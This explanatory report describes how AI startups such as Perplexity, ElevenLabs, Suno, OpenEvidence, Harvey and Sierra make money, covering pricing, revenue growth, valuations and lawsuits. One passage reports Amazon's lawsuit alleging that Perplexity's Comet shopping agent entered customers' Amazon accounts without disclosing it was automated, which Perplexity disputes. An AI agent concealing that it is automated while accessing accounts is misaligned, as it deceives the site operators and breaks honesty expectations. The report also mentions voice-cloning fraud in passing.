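When a user asks Perplexity a question, such as "How do I provide a California employee with health insurance?" (an example from Sacra's *Perplexity*), it runs a web search and passes the question and the top results to a model. The model writes a summary based on those pages, with citations so that the reader can check it. The first version used Microsoft's Bing for search and a model from OpenAI, so Perplexity could launch quickly without building its own model or web index.

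Perplexity now offers many models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to the Financial Times' *Perplexity monthly revenue jumps 50% in pivot from search to AI agents*. A person close to the company told the newspaper that Perplexity's advantage was sending each request to the most efficient model for that task. Perplexity has also adapted open models itself, which makes it less dependent on its suppliers.

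### What customers pay for

Perplexity's free version limits the number of questions and the choice of models. Pro costs $20 a month. Max, introduced in July 2025, costs $200 a month and gives priority access to new products. Businesses pay $40 a month per employee for the standard company plan.

Other companies can pay for API access to put Perplexity's search into their own products. it-daily's *Until 2028* names Zoom and Hewlett Packard as customers. Perplexity hasn't published how much of its revenue comes from the API.

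Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant, in July 2025. It can shop, summarize social media feeds and send emails when the user asks. At first only Max subscribers and people on a waiting list could use it, but Perplexity made it free that October. Comet therefore makes money mostly indirectly, by giving people a reason to use Perplexity every day and perhaps subscribe.

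Perplexity has given up on advertising, which it feared would make people trust its answers less, so it depends on the small fraction of users who pay. In spring 2026 it had more than 100 million monthly users and was collecting about $38 million a month, or about 38 cents per user. Even if all of that had come from $20 monthly subscriptions, it would have had only 1.9 million subscribers, less than 2% of its users.

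Consumer Edge's *Is Perplexity's agentic bet starting to pay off* uses consumer transaction data to attribute nearly 47% of spending on Perplexity over the past year to people with incomes of $150,000 or more. It describes the typical paying user as an older professional.

Perplexity has also given subscriptions away through the Indian phone company Airtel, which began offering its 360 million customers a free year of Pro in July 2025. Sacra reports that monthly users in India rose from about 2.6 million to a peak of 22 million in October, and that nearly 14 million remained in July 2026, six months after the offer closed to new users. Revenue from Indian subscriptions and in-app purchases rose roughly 60% as the free years began to run out. Some of those payments may have been automatic renewals by people who forgot to cancel.

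### Computer and charging by use

The biggest change to the business was Computer, an agent that Perplexity launched on 25 February 2026. According to Linas's newsletter, the customer describes the result they want and Computer breaks the work into smaller tasks. It gives each task to the model that suits it best, runs the tasks in parallel and delivers the finished work. It can use up to 19 models at once. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly eyes another investment in Perplexity AI at a $30B valuation* (2026) lists typical jobs such as editing Word documents, updating Excel spreadsheets and organizing files.

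Max subscribers get 10,000 credits a month for Computer and pay for any further use. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said there is no limit on how much users can spend on the product.

An agent can raise a company's revenue quickly without bringing in many new customers. Perplexity's annualized revenue rose by about $145 million in March, or about $12 million a month. That increase would take 60,000 new Max subscribers at $200 a month, compared with 600,000 new subscribers at $20. Customers who buy extra credits can add even more revenue each.

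Perplexity hasn't said how much of the jump came from new Max subscriptions and how much from extra credits. It gave Max subscribers a one-time bonus of 20,000 credits at launch, so many of them probably didn't run out in the first month. New subscriptions and upgrades may therefore have mattered more in March, and credit purchases more in later months.

Agents also raise Perplexity's model fees, as they did Cursor's. A simple search answer may need only one model request, but an agent makes many and usually resends much of the earlier material with each one. Perplexity pays some of its revenue to OpenAI or Anthropic in these fees, so that money is counted again as their revenue.

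Under a flat subscription, a few heavy users could cost Perplexity more than they paid. Usage-based pricing prevents this if Perplexity prices credits above its costs, but it can still lower the gross margin. For example, if a customer pays $200 a month and costs $50 to serve, Perplexity keeps $150, or 75% of the revenue. If that customer starts spending $1,000 a month and costs $700 to serve, Perplexity keeps $300, twice as much as before, but its gross margin falls to 30%. These amounts are invented, since Perplexity doesn't publish its margins.

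### The path to $1 billion

The Financial Times saw company figures for spring 2026. In August, AAP's *Nvidia discusses Perplexity investment* (2026) relayed The Information's figure of more than $750 million. On 17 November, Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), a one-sentence news item, reported that Srinivas said annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Change from previous figure | Source |
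|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $232 million | – | Sacra estimate |
| Before the new pricing, early 2026 | $305 million | +31% | Financial Times |
| March 2026 | Above $450 million | +48% | Financial Times |
| May 2026 | Above $500 million | +11% | Hwang, from The Information |
| August 2026 | Above $750 million | +50% | AAP, from The Information |
| November 2026 | Above $1 billion | +33% | Srinivas, via Eastmoney |

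Computer and its pricing best explain the March jump. Consumer Edge independently found that spending growth spiked that month. But revenue was apparently already growing quickly, since it rose by almost a third between the end of 2025 and the pricing change. Sacra's estimate for December might be too low, although The Information also puts revenue below $250 million at the start of the year.

Linas gives about $200 million for February, which would mean revenue more than doubled in a month. The Financial Times' figure of $305 million is more reliable because it comes from company figures and matches the reported 50% rise.

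The slowdown between March and May may not be real. The May figure is only a minimum. Asplund estimates in *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* that Perplexity reached $500 million in April, so it may have been well above that by the time of The Information's analysis.

Perplexity doubled its revenue in the six months after May. The other 32 startups together had grown about 50% over the period covered by the May analysis, so Perplexity was probably gaining share within the group. The continued growth also means the March increase was unlikely to be just brief curiosity about a new product. Still, the Financial Times warns that usage revenue is more volatile than subscription revenue. A Perplexity executive told the newspaper that the company was keeping revenue from existing customers at a "strong" rate, but didn't give a number.

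In late 2024, Perplexity projected to investors that its annualized revenue would reach $127 million for 2025 and $656 million by the end of 2026, The Information reported. It beat the first target by more than 80% and the second by more than 50%, with six weeks to spare. Srinivas later set a goal of $1 billion in recurring revenue by 2026, which Perplexity has also reached if annualized revenue counts as recurring revenue.

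### Losses and cloud commitments

Much less is known about Perplexity's costs. The Information obtained financial documents showing that in one year the company had $34 million in revenue and burned about $65 million in cash, so it spent nearly three dollars for each dollar it earned. Much of the spending went to cloud servers and to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The year was almost certainly 2024, because Sacra estimates that annualized revenue rose from $7 million to $63 million during that year, and steady growth between those levels would produce about $35 million in actual revenue.

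Perplexity was still losing money in April 2026, according to the Financial Times. Its revenue has more than doubled since then, but there is no public data on whether its losses have shrunk.

In January 2026, Perplexity signed a three-year, $750 million agreement to use Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Spread evenly, that is $250 million a year, which was slightly more than Perplexity's annualized revenue at the time but only a quarter of it by November. The agreement gives Perplexity access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through Microsoft, so the $750 million probably covers some model fees as well as servers. Adding the full amount to a separate estimate of what Perplexity pays for models would probably count some of those fees twice.

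### Talks with Nvidia and plans to go public

Perplexity's last confirmed funding round was in September 2025, when it raised $200 million at a $20 billion valuation. Investors had valued it at about $500 million at the start of 2024.

In August 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* reported that Nvidia, already a shareholder, was discussing investing in a multibillion-dollar funding round for Perplexity. Nvidia had earlier considered licensing Perplexity's technology and hiring some of its staff, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Perplexity at 30 billion plus valuation*. A $30 billion valuation would have been about 40 times Perplexity's annualized revenue in August, compared with the 15 to 23 times SpaceX agreed to pay for Cursor and the 50 times Cognition was seeking in May.

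It isn't clear how the talks ended. SiliconANGLE noted at the time that there was no guarantee of a deal. In October, *Perplexity Valuation 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) traced most of the valuations in circulation to the 2025 round. Sacra's profile includes revenue for November 2026 but still gives $20 billion as the latest valuation, so a deal had probably not closed by then, though the two companies could still be negotiating or have agreed on terms privately. The $30 billion figure is best understood as a price under discussion.

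Perplexity's plans for going public have also changed. In June 2026 Srinivas said Perplexity still planned to list in 2028 whatever happened to Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares, though he expected "ripple effects" if their listings went badly, according to The Straits Times' *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports* (2026). Dina (2026) points out in *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file* that waiting would let Perplexity see how investors treated the first AI companies to list. Dobler (2026) reports in *Srinivas* that by mid-November Srinivas thought a listing was possible as early as 2027.

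He had earlier wanted Perplexity to have positive EBITDA before going public. EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes and the gradual write-off of assets. Cloud bills and model fees still count as costs, so Perplexity would have to cover both from its own revenue.

### Free answers from Google and ChatGPT

Perplexity's original product, AI search with citations, is now easy to find elsewhere for free. Asplund wrote in *Perplexity at $148M/year* (2025) that every model maker had copied it. ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI has been developing its own search index. Google includes AI answers in its search results and can pay for them from its search advertising business, which Sacra estimates at $260 billion a year. The Information's count excludes Google, so any customers Google takes from Perplexity wouldn't appear in Anthropic and OpenAI's share.

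Google also owns the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, so people see its answers without looking for them. Perplexity has tried to get similar exposure through phone makers. Motorola installs Perplexity's app on new phones, and Samsung uses Perplexity's search in its Bixby assistant.

Perplexity's main response has been to sell completed work. A person who can get a free answer from Google might still pay for a finished spreadsheet or report. Asplund describes this as a bet that complicated jobs favor a company that can combine models from many suppliers, while OpenAI and Google rely on their own. The growth since February suggests that customers value Computer, but it's unclear whether they value the choice of models or would be just as happy with a rival's agent.

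### Lawsuits over content and access

The New York Times and Britannica are among the publishers suing Perplexity for copyright infringement. The dispute concerns Perplexity's basic product, which has to read current web pages to answer questions. A good summary may leave the reader with no reason to visit the publisher's site. If the publishers win, Perplexity may have to pay for licenses or leave those sources out, which would make its answers more expensive to produce or less complete.

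Perplexity denies wrongdoing. It has signed some licensing agreements, including one in October 2025 that lets it show Getty's pictures with credits and links. In November 2026, Apple announced agreements with the Associated Press, the BBC and CNN for its Siri assistant. Those agreements may make it harder for Perplexity to argue that paying for licenses is impractical.

A separate privacy lawsuit alleges that Perplexity shared user data with Google and Meta without consent. Perplexity denies that as well.

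Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet's shopping agent entered customers' Amazon accounts without disclosing that it was automated. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has the same permissions as the customer, and accused Amazon of trying to dictate how people use AI assistants. A federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon, but an appeals court paused the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal. If Amazon wins, other websites could also refuse access to Perplexity's agents.

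## What do ElevenLabs and other startups with their own models sell?

Perplexity's Computer mostly passes work to other companies' models. ElevenLabs has trained its own model for speech, Suno for music and Midjourney for images. These narrower models can be much smaller than the general ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, so a startup can afford to train them. Each company owns the part of the product that customers mainly pay for, so it needs to pay less of its revenue to Anthropic or OpenAI.

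ElevenLabs, Mistral and Cohere all train their own models, but only ElevenLabs is confirmed in the May count. Mistral's and Cohere's models, unlike ElevenLabs's, are general ones that compete directly with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

### How ElevenLabs turns text into speech

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski, school friends from Poland, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. Foreign films on Polish television usually have one narrator who reads every character's lines in a flat voice, and Forbes' *How a Tiny Polish Startup Became the Multi-Billion Dollar Voice of AI* traces the company to their wish to replace this narration. They released their first model in January 2023.

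Modern speech models work much like chatbots. A program called a codec compresses recorded speech into a sequence of codes, each representing a tiny slice of sound. The model trains on a huge number of recordings with their transcripts and learns to predict the next code. Given a new sentence, it produces a sequence of codes, which the codec turns back into sound. ElevenLabs hasn't published the full design of its models, but it mentions a voice codec in its documentation, so they probably work similarly.

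ElevenLabs' *Text to speech* explains that the model also takes emotion from the text, so an exclamation mark or the words "she said excitedly" will change how a sentence sounds. The model reads those words aloud too, so the user has to cut them from the recording. A later model, Eleven v3, accepts stage directions such as "whispers" as tags in the script, according to Sacra's *ElevenLabs*.

Customers can choose a voice from a library or clone one. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* describes two methods. In instant cloning, the customer uploads a minute or two of speech, and the model imitates that sample each time it generates audio. The clone is ready at once because the model doesn't change, but a clone made from calm narration may sound wrong in shouted lines. Professional cloning adjusts the model's parameters to fit the speaker. It reproduces different emotions better but needs more audio,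 ideally 30 minutes to three hours, according to ElevenLabs' *Instant vs professional voice cloning*.

Cloning also makes impersonation easy. Forbes describes a fake Emma Watson voice reading *Mein Kampf* and fraudsters who used cloning tools to pose as people's relatives. ElevenLabs now asks customers to pass a spoken test before they clone a voice. It acknowledges the test only confirms that the customer was present and taking part, and can't guarantee that the uploaded recording is of the same person. The company also sells a tool that checks live calls for synthetic voices.

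### Voice agents, dubbing and music

ElevenLabs' fastest-growing product is ElevenAgents, which companies use to answer phone calls and messages. During a call, one speech model turns the customer's words into text, a language model writes a reply using the company's documents and systems, and another speech model reads the reply aloud. ElevenLabs makes both speech models, but the language model often comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

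ElevenLabs (2026) reported in September that its agents were handling more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February. The agents renew insurance policies, arrange refunds and book medical appointments. Deutsche Telekom, Stripe and the governments of Ukraine and Greece have adopted them this year. According to Sacra, the payments company Klarna uses an ElevenLabs agent as the first point of contact when its 35 million US customers phone for support. In the Czech Republic, agents take about 5,000 calls a day and resolve about 85% of them without human help.

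Dubbing software combines the same technologies to transcribe a video, translate the words and speak them in a copy of the original voice. Sacra estimates that professional dubbing costs more than $100 a minute, so even an imperfect automatic version can appeal to YouTube creators who can't afford a studio. Publishers such as HarperCollins use ElevenLabs for audiobooks, and Epic Games used it to let Fortnite players talk to Darth Vader, with permission from the estate of the actor James Earl Jones.

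In August 2025 ElevenLabs also began selling access to a model that generates whole songs from a description. The company trained the current version only on licensed recordings, working with the music distributor Believe. Customers have generated nearly 14 million songs. ElevenLabs hasn't published its music revenue, but it has cut the price of music through its API by up to half. It seems to be putting growth ahead of income for now.

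Businesses now provide 55% of ElevenLabs' revenue, up from about half in late 2025. The rest comes from creators such as podcasters, authors and video makers.

### How ElevenLabs charges

Creators pay ElevenLabs a monthly subscription for a set amount of generated speech. The free plan includes about 10,000 characters a month, and the $22 plan adds professional voice cloning. ElevenLabs has also introduced pay-as-you-go plans, according to Stripe, which handles its payments.

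Voice agents have their own allowances, measured in minutes of calls. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents pricing* lists plans from free to $990 a month. The $22 plan includes 275 minutes and the $990 plan 12,375. Both work out at 8 cents a minute, the same price as extra minutes. Larger standard plans allow more simultaneous calls and add other features, but only large companies that negotiate their own contracts get a discount on minutes.

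If the average conversation lasted two minutes and every customer paid 8 cents a minute, the agents' 15 million conversations a week would bring in about $125 million a year. That would have been about a fifth of ElevenLabs' revenue in September. The two-minute average is a guess, and actual revenue could easily be lower, because large customers get discounts and text messages cost much less than calls.

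ElevenLabs' *How much does ElevenAgents cost?* says the company passes on the cost of the language model to customers as a separate charge. A customer who picks an expensive model pays the difference, which protects ElevenLabs' margin on the call. Cursor and Perplexity had to redesign their pricing to get similar protection from heavy users.

### ElevenLabs' revenue and valuation

ElevenLabs took about 20 months from its first humanlike model to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue, another 10 months to reach $200 million and five more to reach $300 million, according to *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026).

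| Date | Annual recurring revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $330 million to $350 million | ElevenLabs, in two statements |
| End of March 2026 | About $450 million | Sacra estimate |
| Early May 2026 | Above $500 million | ElevenLabs |
| September 2026 | $600 million | ElevenLabs |
| November 2026 | $700 million | Bloomberg, from an unnamed person |

Both figures for the end of 2025 come from the company. *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in annual revenue* (Gülen, 2026) reports "over $330M" from a January interview with Staniszewski. In May, ElevenLabs gave $350 million as its starting point, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue*. The difference matters little, since revenue grew by at least 43% in about four months from the higher figure and at least 52% from the lower one.

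Growth has slowed since then, to no more than 40% in the six months after early May. The $600 million figure for September is probably out of date rather than a sign that growth stalled, because ElevenLabs reached that level in June, according to Sacra.

In February 2026 ElevenLabs raised $500 million at an $11 billion valuation in a round led by Sequoia. In September its employees sold $300 million of their shares to investors at a $22 billion valuation. Stanciuc (2026), in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company plans another round in early 2027. A $33 billion valuation would be about 47 times its annual recurring revenue.

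### Suno and Midjourney

Suno sells songs to people who mostly aren't musicians. A user types a description, such as "a sad country song about a lost dog", and gets a finished track with vocals and instruments. Subscribers can make more songs and use them commercially. The Information put Suno's annualized revenue above $200 million in its January edition. In February 2026 Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, put it at $300 million, with 2 million paying subscribers. That averages $12.50 a month per subscriber, which is plausible because Suno's main plans cost $10 and $30.

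Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno in June 2024 for copying their recordings to train its model. Suno argued that this was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Warner settled in November 2025 and agreed to license its music, while Universal and Sony continued their cases. Under the Warner agreement, Suno planned to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to limit downloads to paying customers.

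Investors value Suno much less highly than ElevenLabs. A Music Business Worldwide headline, preserved in the link on Noizii's *ElevenLabs in early talks to raise at $33B valuation, report says* (2026), puts the $33 billion valuation ElevenLabs is discussing at more than six times Suno's. Suno is therefore worth at most $5.5 billion, or no more than 18 times its February revenue. The lawsuits may be one reason. Another may be that Suno depends on individuals, who can cancel more easily than a company that has built its call center around a product.

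Midjourney turns written descriptions into images and, since June 2025, short videos. It sells subscriptions for $10 to $120 a month, and in 2025 it licensed some of its technology to Meta. It has grown without venture capital.

Midjourney doesn't publish its revenue, but the two editions of The Information's analysis give rough limits. DigitalToday put OpenEvidence at $150 million, outside January's top ten. If The Information counted OpenEvidence, Midjourney must have been above that. In May, Midjourney wasn't among the startups reported to have passed $500 million, so its annualized revenue was probably between $150 million and $500 million.

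Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued that September. They object to Midjourney training on their films and generating recognizable pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Superman. Midjourney also relies on fair use. The complaint about the pictures is harder to answer than one about training alone, because a jury can compare them with the originals.

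### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral, based in Paris, makes general language models and a chatbot. It releases some models for anyone to download and earns money from API access, subscriptions and contracts with large organizations. Cohere, based in Toronto, sells mainly to companies and governments, particularly banks and others that don't want sensitive data to leave their own servers. Both appeal to governments that would rather not depend on American suppliers.

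Stanciuc reports that Mistral passed $400 million in yearly revenue early in 2026 and that investors valued it at €21 billion in September. Cohere ended 2025 with about $240 million in annual recurring revenue, a figure now nearly a year old.

No public report places Mistral or Cohere among the 32 companies, and there is some evidence that Mistral wasn't included. January's top ten included companies with little more than $200 million in revenue. Mistral was probably well above that by the turn of the year, yet it wasn't on the list. The Information may have left it out or used an older, lower figure. Cohere's case is less clear, because its $240 million was close to the cutoff. If Mistral was also missing in May, adding its $400 million would have lowered the leaders' share only from 89% to about 88.6%.

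| Company | Models | Main buyers | Latest public revenue pace | In the May count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Speech and music | Businesses and creators | $700 million, November 2026 | Yes |
| Suno | Music | Individuals | $300 million, February 2026 | Very probably |
| Midjourney | Images and video | Individuals | Probably $150 million to $500 million, early 2026 | Very probably |
| Mistral | General | Companies and governments | Above $400 million, early 2026 | Unknown |
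| Cohere | General | Companies and governments | About $240 million, end of 2025 | Unknown |

### Does owning a model protect a startup?

A startup that trains its own model spends heavily up front on researchers, data and computing, then a little each time a customer uses the model. Renting a model costs little at first, but the startup owes a fee for every use. As an example with invented prices, suppose a speech model costs $15 million to train and 1 cent a minute to run, while renting a similar one costs 4 cents a minute. A startup that trains its own saves 3 cents a minute, so it recovers the $15 million after 500 million minutes. At 15 million two-minute conversations a week, that would take about four months.

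The saving lasts only as long as the model stays competitive. ElevenLabs has released several generations of speech models since 2023, most recently Eleven v4, so training is closer to a recurring expense than a one-time one. This is harder for Mistral and Cohere, which have to keep improving general models to compete with rivals that have far more money.

ElevenLabs' reported results suggest that a specialized model can be very profitable. Forbes estimated in December 2025 that the company had made $116 million in profit on $193 million of revenue over twelve months, a net margin of 60%. Perplexity and Cursor, by contrast, have spent more than they earned.

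The 60% margin is probably too high, however. It leaves only $77 million for all of ElevenLabs' costs, or about $257,000 for each of its 300 employees, which would have to cover computing as well as pay. Forbes may have missed some expenses. Even at half that margin, ElevenLabs would stand out among AI startups, most of which lose money.

Startups that rent models have grown faster, though. ElevenLabs' revenue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and November 2026, while Perplexity's more than quadrupled. Cursor's more than doubled between February and September. Part of the reason is that demand for the coding and office agents they sell has been exceptionally strong this year. Investors don't seem to pay extra for a company's own model either. The valuation under discussion for ElevenLabs is 47 times revenue, close to Perplexity's 40 times in August and the 50 times that Cognition sought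 in May.

Startups with specialized models still face large rivals. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* shows developers how to use Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which takes a text, a choice of voice and an instruction such as "cheerful and friendly". OpenAI has sold speech models to developers since 2023, and in October 2024 it added one that takes in speech and answers in speech without the separate steps of an ElevenLabs call. This can make conversation faster, but many companies may still prefer the separate steps, which let them check the text of a reply and change the language model without changing the voice.

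ElevenLabs has so far charged more than its competitors. Forbes found its prices up to three times those of the big American companies, and Sacra puts them at five times those of Cartesia, a smaller speech specialist. Customers evidently think its voices sound good enough to justify the higher price. If cheaper voices become good enough for a routine call about a refund, ElevenLabs will struggle to keep charging more, which helps explain why it is putting so much effort into complete agents.

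Agents, however, make ElevenLabs partly dependent on other companies' models, which it had avoided. Dina reports that the company pays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tens of millions of dollars a year for models. That is roughly 3% to 15% of its $600 million in revenue. The share could rise as the agent business grows, although customers cover much of the cost.

Midjourney looks more exposed to competition from chatbots. ChatGPT has had a strong built-in image generator since March 2025, and Google added its own, nicknamed Nano Banana, to Gemini that August. People who already use either chatbot can make pictures without a separate subscription, so Midjourney has to offer a style or degree of control that the chatbots lack. Suno has faced less competition from Google and OpenAI. Google has a music model called Lyria, but as of late 2025 OpenAI was only reported to be developing one.

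Training a model also makes a startup directly responsible for the data it used. A company that rents a model can leave most disputes over training data to its supplier, but Suno and Midjourney have to defend themselves or pay for licenses. ElevenLabs paid for licenses from the start in music, so it can now offer businesses songs with less risk of a lawsuit.

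## What do startups serving doctors, lawyers and customer service teams sell?

Some startups specialize in one profession or department, rather than one type of output as ElevenLabs and Suno do. OpenEvidence answers doctors' medical questions, Abridge writes up their appointments, Harvey helps lawyers with research and documents, Sierra handles customer service and Glean searches a company's internal files. None of these five appears by name in the public summaries of the May analysis. OpenEvidence was probably in the January edition, so it is probably among the other 32. The rest are comparable companies that may or may not be in the count.

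All five build their products in much the same way. They take a general language model, often a rented one, and connect it to the records or literature of one field. They add checks for the mistakes that matter most in that field, then fit the product into software that customers already use. The venture capital firm Madrona, in *Introducing the 2026 Intelligent Applications 40* (2026), describes such companies as connecting an agent to the right context, models and tools for one job, such as reviewing a contract. Rogo and Hebbia do something similar for finance.

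### How OpenEvidence answers a doctor

OpenEvidence uses a professional ID number or hospital email address to confirm that a user is a clinician. The clinician then types a question, such as which antibiotic suits a pneumonia patient with cerebral palsy. OpenEvidence answers with citations, much as Perplexity does, but it searches only licensed medical material, such as journals, treatment guidelines and drug labels, according to Sacra's *OpenEvidence*. The licensed journals include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*.

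Medical studies vary greatly in quality, so OpenEvidence also shows how strong the evidence is. In July 2026 it added a feature that rates sources under GRADE, a standard system for judging medical evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). DigitalToday reports that OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, has said the chatbot is designed to decline a question when it isn't confident. The ratings help a doctor judge the sources, but the model can still misread a good study. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, reports growing doubts about whether the technology is reliable enough for treatment decisions.

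OpenEvidence also works inside some hospitals' own software. Three American hospital groups, Sutter Health, Mount Sinai and Cedars-Sinai, announced between January and May 2026 that they would make it available to their staff. At Mount Sinai, it works inside Epic, a widely used system for patient records. At Cedars-Sinai, a search can take account of the patient's earlier procedures, medications and allergies.

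OpenEvidence has also launched its own medical models. The fastest one responds in about five seconds, and another takes about five minutes to write a research report.

### Could advertising bring in $1 billion?

Doctors use OpenEvidence for free. Drug and medical device makers pay for short video ads matched to the doctor's search, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. At the end of 2025 the company had about $150 million in annualized revenue and, according to The Information, was selling only a tenth of its advertising space. DigitalToday concluded that revenue could exceed $1 billion if OpenEvidence sold the rest.

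Selling all the ad space at the current price per ad would bring in $1.5 billion, so revenue could reach $1 billion even with some discounts. The unsold nine tenths would have to earn $850 million, or about 63% as much per ad as the tenth already sold.

Even that may be optimistic, because the most valuable ad space usually sells first. Several drugmakers might compete to advertise beside a question about an expensive cancer treatment, while a question about a cheap generic antibiotic might attract no advertisers. The claim also depends on doctors accepting ten times as many ads.

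OpenEvidence supported about 18 million consultations in December 2025, so it was earning roughly 69 cents from each one. Selling all its ad space would raise that to almost $7. Sacra reports top prices of $1,000 or more per thousand views, or about $1 a view, so a doctor would see about seven of these ads in every consultation. In mid-2025 the price was $70 to $150 per thousand views, according to Sacra's *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM*. At those prices, reaching that amount would take at least 46 ads per consultation.

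Advertisers would also need to have that much to spend. Doximity, a professional network for doctors that sells marketing to drugmakers, had revenue of $645 million in the year to March 2026. UpToDate, the medical reference service that many hospitals subscribe to, had about $690 million in 2025. OpenEvidence would have to earn more than both combined to reach $1.5 billion. Axios (2025) reported that drugmakers were already moving their spending as ads aimed at patients came under scrutiny, which works in OpenEvidence's favor.

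OpenEvidence could also grow by getting doctors to use it more, since each consultation creates more advertising space. Monthly consultations rose sixfold during 2025 and reached about 20 million in January 2026. At 69 cents per consultation, the company would need 120 million a month to make $1 billion a year. OpenEvidence says more than 65% of US doctors already use it every month, so most of that increase would have to come from existing users asking more questions or from other staff, such as nurses and pharmacists. To reach $1 billion, the company would probably need both much heavier use and more ads per consultation.

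OpenEvidence has made progress toward that in 2026. In July, a person involved in its funding discussions told The Information that its annualized revenue was around $300 million, double what it was about seven months earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026). The same person said the company was breaking even on a cash basis while investing in its own models. If annualized revenue grew steadily, it was about $240 million at the time of the May analysis, a little under 3% of the other 32 startups' combined total.

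In September OpenEvidence raised $250 million at a $15 billion valuation, 50 times its July revenue. Cognition was seeking about the same multiple in May.

### Harvey, Abridge, Sierra and Glean

Harvey sells an assistant for legal research, drafting and document review to law firms and companies' legal departments. *Harvey at $75M ARR* (Asplund, 2025) reports that Harvey originally had a model adapted for law but dropped it and now uses several models. The specialized parts of the product are now mostly outside the models. Harvey connects to Microsoft 365 and to iManage, where many law firms store their documents, and has published its own framework for testing AI on work in a specific field.

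Sacra's *Harvey* estimates that Harvey reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in May 2026, up from $195 million at the end of 2025. That 54% increase is close to the roughly 50% growth of the other 32 startups. The $195 million figure is believable because Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Hits $190m ARR + Building ‘Memory’ Personalisation* (2026) gave almost the same number in January. Harvey was probably too small for The Information's January top ten, so its absence from that list doesn't suggest that the reporters left it out of the wider group.

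Abridge's software listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note. Abridge sells to hospitals and connects its product to Epic, a process that often takes 18 to 24 months, according to Sacra's *OpenEvidence wins physicians bypassing procurement*. OpenEvidence avoided this delay by starting with individual doctors, who needed no budget approval for a free product. It now also offers free visit notes, and Abridge is adding research from medical journals. Abridge's recent revenue isn't well documented.

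Sierra builds agents that answer a company's customers by chat or phone. The agents can process returns and insurance claims or help refinance a mortgage. An agent has to look up the customer's account and follow the company's rules, and it may use 10 to 15 models for a single turn of the conversation, according to ZenML. Bret Taylor, Sierra's co-founder and the chairman of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that annual recurring revenue had reached $100 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. CMSWire reports that it was above $150 million by February 2026.

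Glean lets employees search their company's documents, messages and other internal systems, and can use the results to answer questions or carry out tasks. It has to respect each employee's access rights, or a search could reveal a colleague's salary. AI Brief's *Glean crosses $300M top line as context graphs become AI cost infrastructure* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report from May that Glean's revenue had tripled to $300 million in about 15 months. Glean's chief executive, Arvind Jain, argues that its map of a company's information lets AI tools find answers while processing less text, which would reduce model fees.

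| Company | Main buyers | How it charges | Reported revenue pace | In the May count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Drug and device makers | Advertising | $300 million, July 2026 | Probably |
| Harvey | Law firms and legal departments | Per lawyer | $300 million, May 2026 | Unknown |
| Abridge | Hospitals | Hospital contracts | Not well documented | Unknown |
| Sierra | Large companies | Per conversation or result | Above $150 million, February 2026 | Unknown |
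| Glean | Companies | Subscription plus usage | $300 million, May 2026 | Unknown |

### Charging per user, per result or through advertising

Harvey charges a fixed price per lawyer, which Metronome estimates at $12,000 to $14,400 a year. Law firms therefore know their bill in advance, and Harvey can predict its revenue. Harvey says 142,000 lawyers use its technology. If firms paid $12,000 for each of them, Harvey would earn $1.7 billion a year, but its actual revenue works out to about $2,100 per lawyer. Large firms must be getting big discounts, or many of those lawyers don't have a full paid account.

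A per-user price only loosely reflects the value of the work. A firm pays the same for a lawyer who saves ten hours a week as for one who hardly opens the program. If the software lets the firm manage with fewer lawyers, the firm also needs fewer accounts. Heavy use can also reduce the seller's margins, as it did when Microsoft's GitHub sold its Copilot coding tool per user, according to The Information. GitHub then raised prices for most of its AI features.

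Sierra's customers can pay for each case its agents resolve. Sierra doesn't publish its rates, but Sacra's *Sierra vs Decagon* estimates about $1.50 per resolution. Bordeaux's *Sierra* (2026) puts the average call to a human agent at $10 to $20. If a company gets 1 million calls a year at $15 each and Sierra resolves half of them, the company would pay Sierra $750,000 for work that used to cost $7.5 million. The real saving would be smaller, because the company can't cut staff immediately and people would still handle the harder calls.

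Of the three methods, payment per result ties revenue most closely to the work done. If Sierra's agent fails, Sierra earns nothing for that case but still pays for the models. If the agent improves and handles more cases, revenue rises even as the customer employs fewer people. The price still doesn't fully reflect value, since a flat $1.50 would apply to both a simple delivery question and a complaint that might have lost the company a major customer. Sierra can negotiate different prices for more valuable results, such as a completed sale. It also charges by volume for some routine conversations, whether or not they solve anything.

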